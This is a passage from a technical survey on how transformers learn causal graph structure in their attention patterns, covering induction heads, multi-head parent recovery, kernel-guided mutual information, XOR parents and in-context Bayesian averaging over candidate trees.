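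The stall also depends on the initial weights and the training procedure, not just the data. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) studies the same kind of task, but its initial weights make different heads attend to different tokens from the beginning, and training proceeds in three separate stages. According to Varre and colleagues, these choices eliminate the stepwise learning seen elsewhere.

### What ends the plateau

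The two layers of an induction head depend on each other. Fetching the preceding token in the first layer helps little until the second layer uses it, and matching letters in the second layer helps little until the first layer fetches the right ones. In Nichani and colleagues' theorem, for example, halving the initial strength of the second layer's letter matching doubles the time needed to learn the graph.

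A simplified calculation shows why the change then looks sudden. Let u be the strength of the first layer's preference for the parent and w the strength of the second layer's letter matching, and suppose each grows at a rate equal to the other's current value. If both start at 0.001, both equal 0.001 × eᵗ at time t and reach 1 at about t = 6.9. The improvement in prediction depends on their product, which is still below 1% of its final value at t = 4.6, two-thirds of the way through. The loss can therefore drop suddenly without any change in the data or the training procedure.

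In experiments, the layer that holds the graph tends to learn last. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated sequences of 256 characters from an alphabet of 65, using pair frequencies from a small Shakespeare corpus. These frequencies were the same in every sequence, except that each of a few "trigger" characters was followed by a character chosen afresh for that sequence. The graph is still a chain, but the model needs earlier parts of the sequence only after a trigger.

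To find the order of learning, Bietti and colleagues trained a two-layer model only on the characters that follow repeated triggers, and froze some of its matrices for the first 300 steps. The attention matrices learned nothing until the second layer's output matrix could turn an attended character into a prediction of that character. The output matrix could learn this while attention was still spread evenly. After that, learning the second layer's attention before the first layer's was easier than the reverse, although training them together seemed to help. Bietti and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model, three gradient steps can build the induction head if they update the output matrix first, then the second layer's attention, then the first layer's.

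The opposite order in Nichani and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this, because their second layer starts with some correct letter matching.

Edelman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by calculating the first two gradient steps in a minimal two-letter model. In the first step, the second layer's weights for matching letters grow about four times as much as those for different letters. The first layer learns a preference that is strongest for the current token, fades with distance, and carries no information about the parent. It comes to prefer the preceding token only in the second step. They found less clear evidence for this order in the full transformer.

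The minimal model also predicts a misleading pattern before the right one, and Nichani and colleagues' gradient score shows where it comes from. Suppose each sequence has its own probability a of repeating the previous letter, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The score for the token d steps back is then the average of (2a − 1)ᵈ⁺¹. This is 1/3 for one step back, 1/5 for three and 1/7 for five, but zero for every even number of steps, because rules that favor repeating and rules that favor switching cancel out. Edelman and colleagues observed the same alternation in the transformer's first layer shortly before the second drop in loss. At this stage, taking the largest entry in each row could still identify the parent, but accepting every entry above a cut-off could also record tokens three and five steps back as parents.

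Edelman and colleagues also tested whether the frequency solution helps or hinders learning. When they changed the training rules so that both letters were about equally common, letter frequencies no longer helped with prediction, and the model learned to count pairs much faster, without a long plateau. This held even when they tested the model on sequences from the original distribution. The result suggests that the easier solution delays the better one, although the change also altered which rules the model saw, which may have contributed to the speed-up. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that Edelman and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of training data. The stages might look different with a finite set of sequences.

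An experiment on a related task supports the idea that the induction head needs no intermediate solution. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* describes the trained weights by 19 numbers and finds that the fall in loss coincides with the growth of three of them, which together form an induction head. When training could change only these three, the head appeared slightly earlier. This is stronger evidence than removing a head from a finished model, which, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, shows only that the model needs the head, not that the head's formation produced the ability.

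### Chains that appear unevenly or not at all

Even after the first layer starts to learn, the chain may not appear at every position at the same time. In Bietti and colleagues' model, the link to the preceding token formed much faster at the first 64 positions than at later ones, and some late links remained weak after training. They attribute this to the task, which only requires the model to find the first occurrence of a trigger, usually early in the sequence. Someone reading the graph from the weights would see the chain weaken at later positions, although the generator applied the same dependence throughout. This problem is less likely in Edelman and colleagues' transformer, which encodes position as the distance between tokens and uses the same weights at every position.

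Links can also be missed when a layer has several heads. When Bietti and colleagues gave each layer four heads, attention to the preceding token came mostly from one first-layer head. Anyone who inspected only the other three could conclude that the model had not found the chain.

Some models are too shallow to use the chain, so it cannot appear in them. Edelman and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer never did noticeably better than the frequency strategy, even after eight times as much training. In an initial experiment by Bietti and colleagues, two-layer models predicted the characters after repeated triggers with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

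A single layer is enough when the rule never changes, because the model can store the rule in its weights. Makkuva and colleagues studied this case with two letters, sequences of 1,024 tokens, and a transformer with one attention head, a feed-forward layer and four-dimensional vectors. They used weight tying, a common practice in which the same vectors encode tokens at the input and score them at the output. On the chain described earlier, with switching probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the model always predicted a 1 with probability of about 0.38, the overall frequency of 1s, whatever the input.

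Makkuva and colleagues proved that such a solution is a local minimum whenever the two switching probabilities add up to more than 1, so small changes to the weights cannot reduce the loss. A rough explanation is that in these chains a 1 is less likely after a 1 than after a 0, but with tied weights, a small token vector passed straight from input to output makes a repeat more likely. Untying the weights turned the solution into a saddle point, where some small changes do reduce the loss, and training reached the true rule. Models with two or more layers also reached it, after a plateau at the frequency loss.

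The attention of the successful one-layer models did not show the graph either. On a chain with switching probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the tied model learned the correct rule, but the attention output made up only about 1% of the vector that the attention layer passed on, averaged over five runs. The model needs only the current token to predict the next one, and the residual stream carries that token past the attention layer, so attention could take almost any form without affecting the prediction. The same applies to most characters in Bietti and colleagues' data, where the feed-forward layer learned the fixed pair frequencies well before the induction head formed. At that stage, the model already used the parent of almost every token it predicted, but its attention did not yet show the chain.

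Without the direct route, attention must carry the current token, but its pattern may not sharpen steadily. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer without this route on Markov chains and reports four stages, including one in which attention grows and a later one in which it becomes diluted. The model has no information about position, so its attention scores depend only on the letters. It cannot distinguish the current token from an earlier one with the same letter, and its attention pattern cannot mark a parent by position.

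### Checking whether training has reached the pattern

A flat attention pattern is therefore weak evidence that the data have no chain. The loss can help narrow down the explanation, because with synthetic data researchers can calculate both the loss of a predictor that uses only letter frequencies and the minimum possible loss. If the model's loss is close to the frequency predictor's and clearly above the minimum, training is unfinished or stuck, and flat attention is not evidence about whether the dependence exists. If the model's loss is close to the minimum but attention is still flat, the model may be using the parent through another route, as in Makkuva and colleagues' successful runs. When the frequency predictor's loss is itself close to the minimum, this test cannot separate the cases, and a direct estimate of the mutual information between neighbouring tokens is more useful.

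For language models, the minimum loss is unknown, so researchers have to follow the pattern itself over time. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A few widely spaced checkpoints can miss such a window. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found that the public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models, were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to show how the heads formed. The researchers therefore trained a 14-million-parameter version from scratch and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. These checkpoints showed the scores of the future induction heads rising while other heads remained inactive.

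## Several parents per token: dividing a graph among attention heads

When a token depends on two earlier tokens, its row of the adjacency matrix contains two 1s. A single attention head could put half its attention on each parent, but it would return the average of their letters, so a token whose parents hold A and B would look the same as one whose parents hold B and A. The network needs one head for each parent to keep them apart.

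### One head for each parent

Nichani and colleagues extended their task to graphs in which every token is either a root or has exactly k parents. The transition rule has one row for each combination of parent letters, so with ten letters and two parents it has 100 rows. The generator still draws a new rule for each sequence. The model predicts the token that follows the sequence, and that token also has k parents in the sequence.

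The hand-built network has k heads in the first layer. At each position, the first head copies the earliest parent of that position's token, the second head copies the next parent, and so on. At the last position, the heads instead copy the parents of the token the model has to predict. The second layer scores each position by β₂ times the number of its copied letters that match those at the last position. With a large β₂, only positions where all k letters match receive attention, and the prediction is the frequency of each letter at those positions.

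For example, suppose each token depends on the two tokens before it and the sequence is A B C A B A A B. The next token's parents are A and B. Tokens 3 and 6 (C and A) also follow an A and a B, so the correct estimate is half C and half A. The hand-built network gives C, A and B a third each, because the last position also matches itself and adds its own B to the count. This error shrinks as the number of true matches grows.

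The last position also makes the graph harder to read from the attention. In the example, rows 3 to 7 each mark the two positions before their token, but row 8 marks positions 7 and 8. Reading row 8 like the others would make token 8 its own parent.

Nichani and colleagues then trained two-layer disentangled transformers with k heads per layer on three graphs. In the first, each token depended on the two before it. In the second, token i depended on token i − 1 and on the token at position (i − 1)/2, rounded down, so the distance to one parent grew along the sequence. In the third, each token depended on the three before it. In all three cases, each first-layer head attended to one parent of each token, and together the heads covered the graph. They showed this with plots of the trained weights but reported no recovery rates, and they did not prove that training leads to this division among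 heads.

Symmetry between heads makes a proof difficult. Heads that all start at zero receive identical gradients and stay identical, so Nichani and colleagues gave the multi-parent networks small random starting weights, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A proof would have to follow how the small initial differences between heads grow until each head attends to its own parent.

### Why mutual information sends every head to the same token

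In *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the training objective. They started from the rule for trees, which picks the earlier token with the highest mutual information as each token's parent. A single head can apply this rule by maximising the sum of I(i; j) × a(i, j) over all pairs, where I(i; j) is the mutual information between tokens i and j and a(i, j) is again the attention from i to j.

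The obvious extension to K heads sums the same expression over all heads. Every head then maximises the same scores, so they all attend to the same token and miss the other parents. Cheng and colleagues call this head collapse. They observed it on a graph of ten tokens where eight tokens had two parents each. Both heads learned the same pattern and found only one parent per token, whether the score was ordinary mutual information or the χ² version.

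Random starting weights would not help here, because nothing in this objective links the heads. With a prediction loss, a head adds little if it copies a parent that another head already copies, so the loss favours heads that copy different parents. Heads can still copy the same parent for a long time, as they did during the second plateau in Varre and colleagues' experiment.

Mutual information has another weakness when a token has several parents, because the highest-scoring token may not be a parent. Suppose token 1 is a fair bit, tokens 2, 3 and 4 each copy it correctly with probability 0.9, and token 5 takes the majority value of tokens 2, 3 and 4. Token 5 agrees with each of its parents 91% of the time but with its grandparent, token 1, 97.2% of the time. The mutual information is 0.56 bits with each parent and 0.82 bits with the grandparent. This is consistent with the data processing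 inequality, which only guarantees that the three parents together have at least as much mutual information with token 5 as the grandparent does.

### A separate score for each head

Cheng and colleagues use the marginal rule π_ℓ(y | z) to give each head its own target. This rule is the probability that a child holds letter y when its ℓ-th parent holds z, averaged over the letters of the other parents. They number parents by position, starting with the earliest.

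Let p(y, z) be the probability that token i holds y and token j holds z, and let r = p(y, z) / (p(y) p(z)). As before, mutual information sums p(y) p(z) f(r) over all pairs of letters, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Kernel-guided mutual information, named after the transition rule or "kernel", multiplies each term by a weight:

Ĩ_ℓ(i; j) = average over π of Σ [p(z) π_ℓ(y | z) / p(y, z)] × p(y) p(z) f(r).

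The weight compares how often the pair of letters would occur if j were the ℓ-th parent of i with how often it does occur. If the two frequencies are equal for every pair, all the weights are 1 and the score is the ordinary mutual information. If the tokens are independent, the score is zero.

Taking f(r) = r log r, which Cheng and colleagues call the KL version after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, simplifies the score to

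Ĩ_ℓ(i; j) = average over π of Σ p(z) π_ℓ(y | z) log r.

If every token has the same overall letter frequencies, this score is highest for the candidate whose joint distribution with i is closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the one that the ℓ-th marginal rule implies. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match exactly.

The method assumes that each parent has a different marginal rule. This excludes rules that treat all parents alike, such as the majority rule above when the parents are interchangeable, because two heads with the same marginal rule would have the same scores and could not be distinguished.

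Cheng and colleagues prove two results about gradient ascent from zero weights, in time polynomial in the number of tokens. The first concerns the information gap, the difference between the best candidate's score and the runner-up's. If the estimated scores are accurate to within a quarter of this gap, each head puts almost all its attention on its best candidate, while a root spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier tokens. The second is that, in the KL version, the best candidate for head ℓ is the ℓ-th parent, so each head would mark a different parent and together the heads would reproduce the adjacency matrix.

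### A four-token counterexample

The proof of the second result assumes that every token has the same letter frequencies, and that every child and its ℓ-th parent have the joint distribution that the marginal rule implies. Cheng and colleagues prove these properties for a chain in which each token depends on the K tokens just before it, and they state that the extension to general graphs follows. A small example shows that it does not follow for every graph. The example is not in their paper, but its graph matches the first four tokens of the one in their experiments.

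Tokens 1 and 2 are roots, token 3 depends on tokens 1 and 2, and token 4 depends on tokens 1 and 3. All tokens are bits, and the probability that a child is 1 depends on its two parents.

| Earlier parent | Later parent | Probability that the child is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

Under this rule's stationary distribution, the two roots are independent fair bits. The marginal rule for the earlier parent gives a 1 with probability 0.25 after a 0 and 0.75 after a 1. The marginal rule for the later parent gives a 1 with probability 0.5 after either value. The two marginal rules are distinct, and every probability is positive, as Cheng and colleagues require.

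However, token 4 equals 1 with probability 0.425 instead of 0.5. Its parents are not independent, because token 3 depends on token 1. The exact KL scores for token 4, in bits, are as follows.

| Candidate | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 (earlier parent) | 0.183 | −0.229 |
| Token 2 (not a parent) | 0.060 | −0.006 |
| Token 3 (later parent) | 0.139 | −0.050 |

Head 1 correctly selects token 1, but head 2 selects token 2 instead of token 3. The marginal rule for the later parent describes a token that, considered alone, is unrelated to the child. Token 2 fits that description better because it influences token 4 only weakly and through token 3, whereas token 3 shares a cause with token 4. The information gap is positive for every head and token, so the theorem's other conditions hold. The theorem is therefore too broad as stated, although it holds when every token's parents have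 the joint distribution the proof assumes, as in the chain.

### Recovery on ten tokens

Whether the method succeeds on a graph like this depends on the transition rule. In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues used sequences of ten tokens, each taking one of three letters. Two tokens were roots and the other eight had two parents each, for 16 edges. They used the same transition rule for all sequences and trained one attention layer with two heads. The combined attention of the two heads matched the adjacency matrix in both the KL version, which used exact scores, and the χ² version, which used estimated scores.

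They also compared the KL version with five established methods on five datasets of 10,000 samples each, using the F1 score and structural Hamming distance. The F1 score combines precision (the share of reported edges that are real) and recall (the share of real edges that the method reports) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a perfect graph scores 1. Structural Hamming distance counts the edge additions, removals and reversals needed to correct the estimated graph, so a perfect graph scores 0. The collapsed heads described earlier found eight of the 16 edges and no false ones, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5, an F1 of 0.67 and a distance of 8.

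| Method | Uses the token order | F1 | Structural Hamming distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-guided attention (KL) | Yes | 1.000 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Hill climbing | Yes | 1.000 | 0 | 1.134 |
| A* search | Yes | 1.000 | 0 | 1.113 |
| MMHC | No | 0.581 | 6.0 | 1.830 |
| PC | No | 0.267 | 11.6 | 0.096 |
| NOTEARS | Yes | 0.210 | 22.2 | 7.279 |

The order explains much of the difference. Cheng and colleagues adapted NOTEARS, hill climbing and A* search to use it, but they report no such change for PC and MMHC. Without the order, those two methods would also have to infer the direction of each edge. Among the methods that had the order, only NOTEARS failed. It fits linear equations, which suit numerical measurements better than three arbitrary letters. If the comparison used the 16-edge graph, an empty graph would have a distance of 16, which is smaller than the distance for NOTEARS.

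This leaves hill climbing and A* search as the informative comparisons, and both also recovered the graph perfectly. The attention method was about 20 times faster than either, but the paper does not say whether the 0.057 seconds includes computing the scores. It also does not say whether the scores were exact, as in the main KL experiment, or estimated from the 10,000 samples. If they were exact, the method had information that the others had to extract from data.

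### Spare heads

In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues test a graph whose tokens have different numbers of parents. It also has ten tokens: two roots, three with one parent and five with two. They require the one-parent rule to be the marginal of the two-parent rule, so that one set of scores works for both kinds of token.

When a token has only one parent, the two heads cannot each attend to a different parent. For tokens 3 and 9, both heads concentrated their attention on the same parent. For token 7, one head concentrated its attention on the parent, token 5, while the other spread its attention over tokens that were not parents. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a reader can still find the right parents by keeping only the heads whose attention is concentrated. Taking the largest entry from every head would give token 7 a false second parent.

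Duplicated attention is harder to interpret when the number of parents is unknown. If two heads attend to the same token, the child may have only one parent, or the heads may have collapsed onto one parent and missed another. The attention pattern looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires further evidence, such as whether predictions improve when the model can also use another token.

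### What the objective requires

The trained network in these experiments outputs its attention pattern, not a prediction, and its attention scores depend only on position. The tokens therefore affect training only through a table of scores computed in advance. Each row of each head follows the same kind of gradient as in Nichani and colleagues' one-parent theorem, with the kernel-guided score in place of g. Gradient ascent finds the largest entry in each row of the table, which a direct search would also find.

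Computing the table requires the marginal rule for each parent, but estimating that rule from ordinary tokens would require knowing their parents. In the χ² version, Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by adding extra tokens to each sequence. They draw K tokens uniformly and then one child of those K tokens, in a known order, so every sequence includes one labelled example of the rule. The method also requires knowing K.

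The extra tokens do not match the definition exactly, because the marginal rule averages over the other parents according to their stationary distribution, while the extra parents are uniform and independent. The two averages agree when the stationary distribution is uniform but can differ otherwise, and the proof that the estimates are accurate does not account for this difference.

These experiments therefore show that the attention weights of several heads can represent a graph with several parents per token, and that gradient ascent can find such weights when the right scores are available. They do not show whether training on next-token prediction would also produce such weights. Nichani and colleagues' three networks are more direct evidence on that question, since they learned from a prediction loss without a table of scores.

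### Parents that carry no information alone

Every score discussed so far compares a token with one candidate at a time, and this can fail completely. Suppose a child is the XOR of two independent fair bits (1 if they differ, 0 if they are equal), and the generator then flips the result with probability 0.1. If the first parent is 0, the child probably equals the second parent, and if the first parent is 1, the child probably differs from it. Since the second parent is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is the child in either case. By symmetry, the child is also a fair bit given only the second parent.

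Each parent alone has zero mutual information with the child. Both together have

1 − [0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9)] = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

A method that looks for the best single parent would classify this child as a root. Kernel-guided mutual information does not help, because it assumes the two marginal rules are distinct, and here both give each letter a probability of 0.5. A method that scored pairs of candidates would succeed, but at position 20 it would have to compare 171 pairs instead of 19 single tokens.

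XOR is an extreme case of a common pattern, in which one parent alone carries little information about the token. If each row of a two-parent rule is an independent random draw, as in Nichani and colleagues' experiments, the marginal rule for one parent averages over all the letters of the other, which cancels most of the variation. With ten letters, a single parent then carries roughly a tenth of the χ² information that the pair carries. With three parents, the share falls to roughly a hundredth. The trained heads in those experiments still learned to attend to the correct parents, but random rules, unlike XOR, rarely leave a parent with no information of its own.

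### Whether training finds such parents

A prediction loss can depend on several parents jointly. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) studies sequences of d random bits, each +1 or −1, whose label is minus the product of two bits at unknown positions. The model has one attention layer with two heads. Each head returns the attention-weighted average of the bits, and the output is minus the product of the two averages.

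Multiplying the two heads' outputs lets the model find bits that are individually uninformative. Let a₁ and a₂ be the first head's attention on the two relevant bits, and b₁ and b₂ the second head's. Over random sequences, the average product of the model's output and the label is a₁b₂ + a₂b₁, so increasing a₁ raises this average in proportion to b₂. At the start of training, each head gives every position about 1/d of its attention, so this signal is small but not zero. If the generator also flipped a tenth of the labels, the signal would fall only to 0.8 of its size.

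Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that a single gradient step is enough for each head to find a different bit, with high probability over the random starting weights. The learning rate must be very large, at least m^(3/2) × d², where m is the length of the position vectors. After this step, the loss on every input is at most of order d^(−C) for some positive constant C.

This is the closest result to the XOR question, but it depends on a favourable design. The model is built to multiply its two heads together, so it does not have to learn that the bits interact. The heads start at exactly opposite points, as far apart as possible, which helps them specialise. The positions and the rule are the same in every sequence, and the theorem uses the exact average over all possible inputs. A transformer that had to learn a new rule from each sequence would have to find the parents and how they combine at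 the same time.

Learning also becomes harder as the number of parents grows. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) trained transformers to compute parity, the XOR of k secret bits, on 30-bit sequences. Without intermediate steps, the number of training samples needed rose exponentially with k, for models ranging from one layer with one head to four layers with four heads. Training needed far fewer samples when the sequences included the intermediate results. The paper's theory shows that attention then becomes readable because each step depends only on the current token and one secret bit, and attention concentrates almost entirely on that bit.

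*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) also breaks parity into two-bit steps. It proves that reinforcement learning leads attention to the relevant positions, given a large learning rate or enough iterations. Supervised fine-tuning can also learn the function, but it learns the steps one after another, while reinforcement learning learns them all at once. In both papers, the added steps change the graph by replacing a child that has many parents with a series of children that each have few. The attention shows the parents of these intermediate tokens, and a reader has to combine them to find the original parent set.

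A model can also predict an XOR child correctly even when its attention doesn't identify the parents. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) constructs two one-layer transformers that compute the parity of k hidden bits among d input bits. In the first, a single head spreads its attention evenly over the k relevant bits, and the feed-forward part computes the parity from their average. This works because parity depends only on how many bits are 1. In the second, attention is uniform over all d bits, and a deeper feed-forward part selects the relevant ones. The first transformer's attention shows the whole parent set in one row, but the second's looks like the row of a root.

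Having as many heads as parents does not guarantee one parent per head either. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer without feed-forward layers needs k heads to compute the parity of k bits, and that k are enough. In its construction, each head's softmax denominator depends on how many input bits are 1, so reading each head as pointing to a single parent would give the wrong graph.

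## A new tree for every prompt: attention as a probability over parents

In the cases so far, every training sequence came from the same graph, so a transformer could store that graph in its weights. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) swap the fixed and changing parts of the task, keeping one transition rule throughout training and drawing a new tree for every prompt. The weights of their trained networks hold the logarithm of the rule, and the tree appears only in the attention pattern the network computes for each prompt.

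### The task

A prompt consists of L + 1 sequences of H tokens, all from the same tree. For every token after the first, the generator picks a parent uniformly from the earlier positions, so the first token is the only root. With H = 10 there are 9! = 362,880 possible trees. The network has to predict the tokens of the last sequence, and it can infer the tree from the L example sequences before it. It needs several examples because each sequence contains every parent-child pair only once.

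Wei and colleagues draw the rule once per training run, whereas Nichani and colleagues drew a new one for every sequence. Wei and colleagues' network can therefore learn the rule over many prompts and needs the current prompt only to infer the tree. They again draw each row of the rule from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1.

### Scoring candidate parents

If the network knew a token's parent, it could predict the token from the rule's row for the parent's letter. Since it doesn't, the best strategy is to average the predictions for each candidate parent, weighting each by that parent's probability given the examples. This is Bayesian model averaging. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, recommend it over the standard practice of selecting one model and acting as if it had generated the data, which makes analysts overconfident. Fragoso and Louzada (2015)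 add that the averaged prediction has a lower expected loss under a logarithmic score, the kind of score transformers minimise in next-token training.

For this task, the weights follow from Bayes' rule in three steps.

1. The probability that j is the parent of token h is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the examples if j is the parent. Every candidate has the same prior, 1/(h − 1), so the prior cancels.
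2. The probability of one example is a product with one factor per token: the probability of the root's letter, and π(token's letter | parent's letter) for each other token. Only the factor for token h depends on j, so the others cancel.
3. The examples are independent once the tree is given, so the remaining factors multiply across examples and their logarithms add.

Each candidate therefore has a score, which is a summed log-likelihood, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

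S(h, j) = Σ over examples of log π(letter at h | letter at j)

P(j is the parent of h) = exp S(h, j) / Σₖ exp S(h, k), with k running over the positions before h.

The generator chooses each parent independently, so the probability of a tree is the product of its edge probabilities. With H = 10, this means computing 45 scores instead of enumerating 362,880 trees. The earlier tokens of the last sequence add no evidence about token h's parent, because their factors don't involve that edge.

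### How two layers compute the probabilities

Attention also applies softmax to scores, so a head whose score for h and j equals S(h, j) produces these probabilities as its attention pattern. But the evidence is spread over L separate sequences, so Wei and colleagues build a two-layer network that first collects the evidence and then adds it up.

The first layer has one head for each of the L examples. Attention in this layer depends on the number of examples back and the offset within the sequence. Head k attends to the same position k examples back, so for each position in the last sequence, the L heads together append the letters at that position in all the examples.

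The second layer has one head, whose weight matrix is block-diagonal, with one block per example. Each block contains log π. Because the letters are one-hot codes, multiplying a block by the letter fetched for j on one side and the letter fetched for h on the other gives log π(letter at h | letter at j) for that example. Summing over the blocks gives S(h, j). After softmax, the head averages the candidates' letters in the last sequence, and an output matrix, which also contains log π, turns the average into a prediction.

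Suppose the alphabet has ten letters, a child repeats its parent's letter with probability 0.55, and each of the other nine letters has probability 0.05. The prompt contains three examples.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | A | B | B |
| Example 2 | C | C | A |
| Example 3 | B | D | D |
| Last sequence | E | A | ? |

At position 3 the first layer fetches B, A and D, in that order. At position 1 it fetches A, C and B, none of which match the position 3 tokens slot by slot, so token 1 scores 3 × log 0.05 = −8.99. At position 2 it fetches B, C and D, two of which match, so token 2 scores 2 × log 0.55 + log 0.05 = −4.19. The second layer puts 0.992 of its attention on token 2 and 0.008 on token 1, and the network predicts an A with probability about 0.54.

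The network's attention equals the Bayesian probabilities, but its prediction can differ from the Bayesian one. *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes Bayesian model averaging as a linear pool, a weighted average of the candidates' probabilities. The network applies its final softmax after averaging, so it averages log-probabilities instead. If its attention were split evenly between a candidate holding an A and one holding a B, Bayesian model averaging would give each of these letters a probability of 0.30, while the network would give each 0.23. The two predictions agree once the attention concentrates on one candidate.

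*Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) divides the work similarly for causal discovery when the order of the variables is unknown. A block of fixed weights carries out one update of an existing solver. The prompt holds the current estimate of the weighted graph and a multiplier, both of which the next update needs. The stopping rule is outside the network.

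### How quickly the evidence accumulates

The same copying rule shows how many examples the network needs, though this example is not in Wei and colleagues' paper. A child matches its parent with probability 0.55 and its grandparent with probability 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.325. Each match adds log 0.55 to a candidate's score and each mismatch adds log 0.05, a difference of log 11, or about 2.40 nats (units of natural logarithm). The parent therefore outscores the grandparent by an average of (0.55 − 0.325) × 2.40 = 0.54 nats per example. After ten examples, the average log-odds in the parent's favor are 5.4, or odds of about 220 to 1.

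| Earlier token | Probability of a match | Average score per example | Average log-odds for the parent after 10 examples | Corresponding odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.55 | −1.68 | | |
| Grandparent or sibling | 0.325 | −2.22 | 5.4 | 220 to 1 |
| Relative three edges away | 0.2125 | −2.49 | 8.1 | 3,300 to 1 |
| Very distant relative | about 0.1 | −2.76 | 10.8 | 49,000 to 1 |

Individual prompts vary widely around these averages. An example in which the child matches only the parent has probability 0.2475 and multiplies the odds by 11. One in which the child matches only the grandparent has probability 0.0225 and divides the odds by 11. Other examples leave the odds unchanged. After ten examples, the two candidates are exactly tied in about 9% of prompts, and the grandparent is ahead in about 2%. When the grandparent is ahead, even a perfect network would attend to the wrong token,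 and a readout that takes the largest entry would record a false edge.

Evenly spread attention marked a root in Nichani and colleagues' task, but here every token after the first has a parent, so spread attention means that the examples do not yet determine which token is the parent. If the trees could have several roots, the network would need an extra candidate parent, such as a beginning-of-sequence token.

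The probabilities are also correct only if the stored rule is correct. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) reports that when the assumed models are wrong, the posterior tends to collapse too readily on one of them. Suppose a network has learned the copying rule, but in its prompts a child instead takes the letter after its parent's (with A following J) with probability 0.55. A child then matches its parent only 5% of the time but matches a sibling 32.5% of the time, because siblings often both take the letter after their parent's. After ten examples, the average log-odds favour an earlier sibling over the true parent by about 730 to 1, and more examples strengthen this error. Nichani and colleagues' network has the opposite weakness, because it adapts to a new rule but not to a new graph.

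### What the theorems guarantee

Wei and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns the hand-built network, with one first-layer head per example, log π in every diagonal block of the second layer, and an output matrix whose rows give π after softmax. As the first layer's attention concentrates entirely on its target, the second layer's attention converges to the Bayesian probabilities. If the number of examples also grows without limit and the conditions of Theorem 2 hold, the prediction converges to the true rule applied to the true parent's letter. The theorem does not show that training finds this network.

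Theorem 2 states that the attention on the true parent approaches 1 as the number of examples grows. It requires three conditions:

- every probability in the rule is at least γ/d, where d is the size of the alphabet and γ is positive;
- every token takes each letter with a probability above some positive δ;
- each token has nonzero mutual information with its parent.

Unlike the one-parent theorem, it does not require the letter frequencies to be stationary.

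The proof compares each candidate's average score per example. For the true parent, this average equals I(h; parent) − H(h), where I is mutual information in nats and H(h) is the entropy of token h. For any other candidate j, it is at most I(h; j) − H(h), because scoring a pair with the wrong conditional probabilities can only lower the average. By a strict form of the data processing inequality, I(h; j) is smaller than I(h; parent). The gap between the parent's total score and any other candidate's therefore grows in proportion to the number of examples, while chance fluctuations grow only as the square root of that number.

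Under the copying rule, the parent leads the grandparent by 0.54 nats. Token h shares 0.63 nats of information with its parent and 0.19 with its grandparent, which accounts for 0.44 of the lead. The other 0.10 arises because the network scores the grandparent with the one-step rule, which does not describe how a grandparent and grandchild are related.

Theorem 2 does not specify how many examples are needed. The lemmas behind it imply a lead of at least δγ × I(h; parent) per example, which for the copying rule is about 0.031 nats, or one seventeenth of the actual lead. As with the one-parent theorem, the bound is practically useless for Dirichlet rules with α = 0.1, although the actual lead can still be large.

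Theorem 3 is about the start of training. It assumes stationary letter frequencies, a first layer and an output matrix that already have their final form, a second-layer matrix of zeros, and a network that initially predicts the stationary distribution for any input. Under these conditions, the gradient with respect to the score of candidate j for token h is

g(h, j) / (h − 1),

where g is the score that drives the one-parent theorem. It is at least as large at the true parent as at any other candidate, and Wei and colleagues also find the tree in a plot of these gradients.

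This is much weaker than the guarantee for a fixed tree. With a fixed tree, the scores were the trained weights, so a larger gradient at the parent meant that the weights came to encode the graph. Here the network computes the scores from the examples and a matrix that all trees share. Theorem 3 shows that the first gradient contains information about the current tree, but it does not show that training turns the shared matrix into log π. The proof also replaces the network's average of log-probabilities with an average of probabilities, so it describes a slightly different model from the one in the experiments.

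### What trained networks learn

Wei and colleagues tested this by training a network on prompts with ten examples of ten tokens each, drawn from a five-letter alphabet. The first layer had ten heads with random starting weights, and the second-layer and output matrices started at zero. Training took 1,024 steps, with 1,024 new prompts per step. In the six prompts they plot, the second layer's attention matched the true parents, although the tree differed from prompt to prompt.

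The trained weights resembled the hand-built ones. In seven of the ten first-layer heads, the largest weight was on the same position within the sequence. The second-layer matrix had visible diagonal blocks for these seven heads, and the output matrix was close to log π. The other three heads and their blocks did not have this form.

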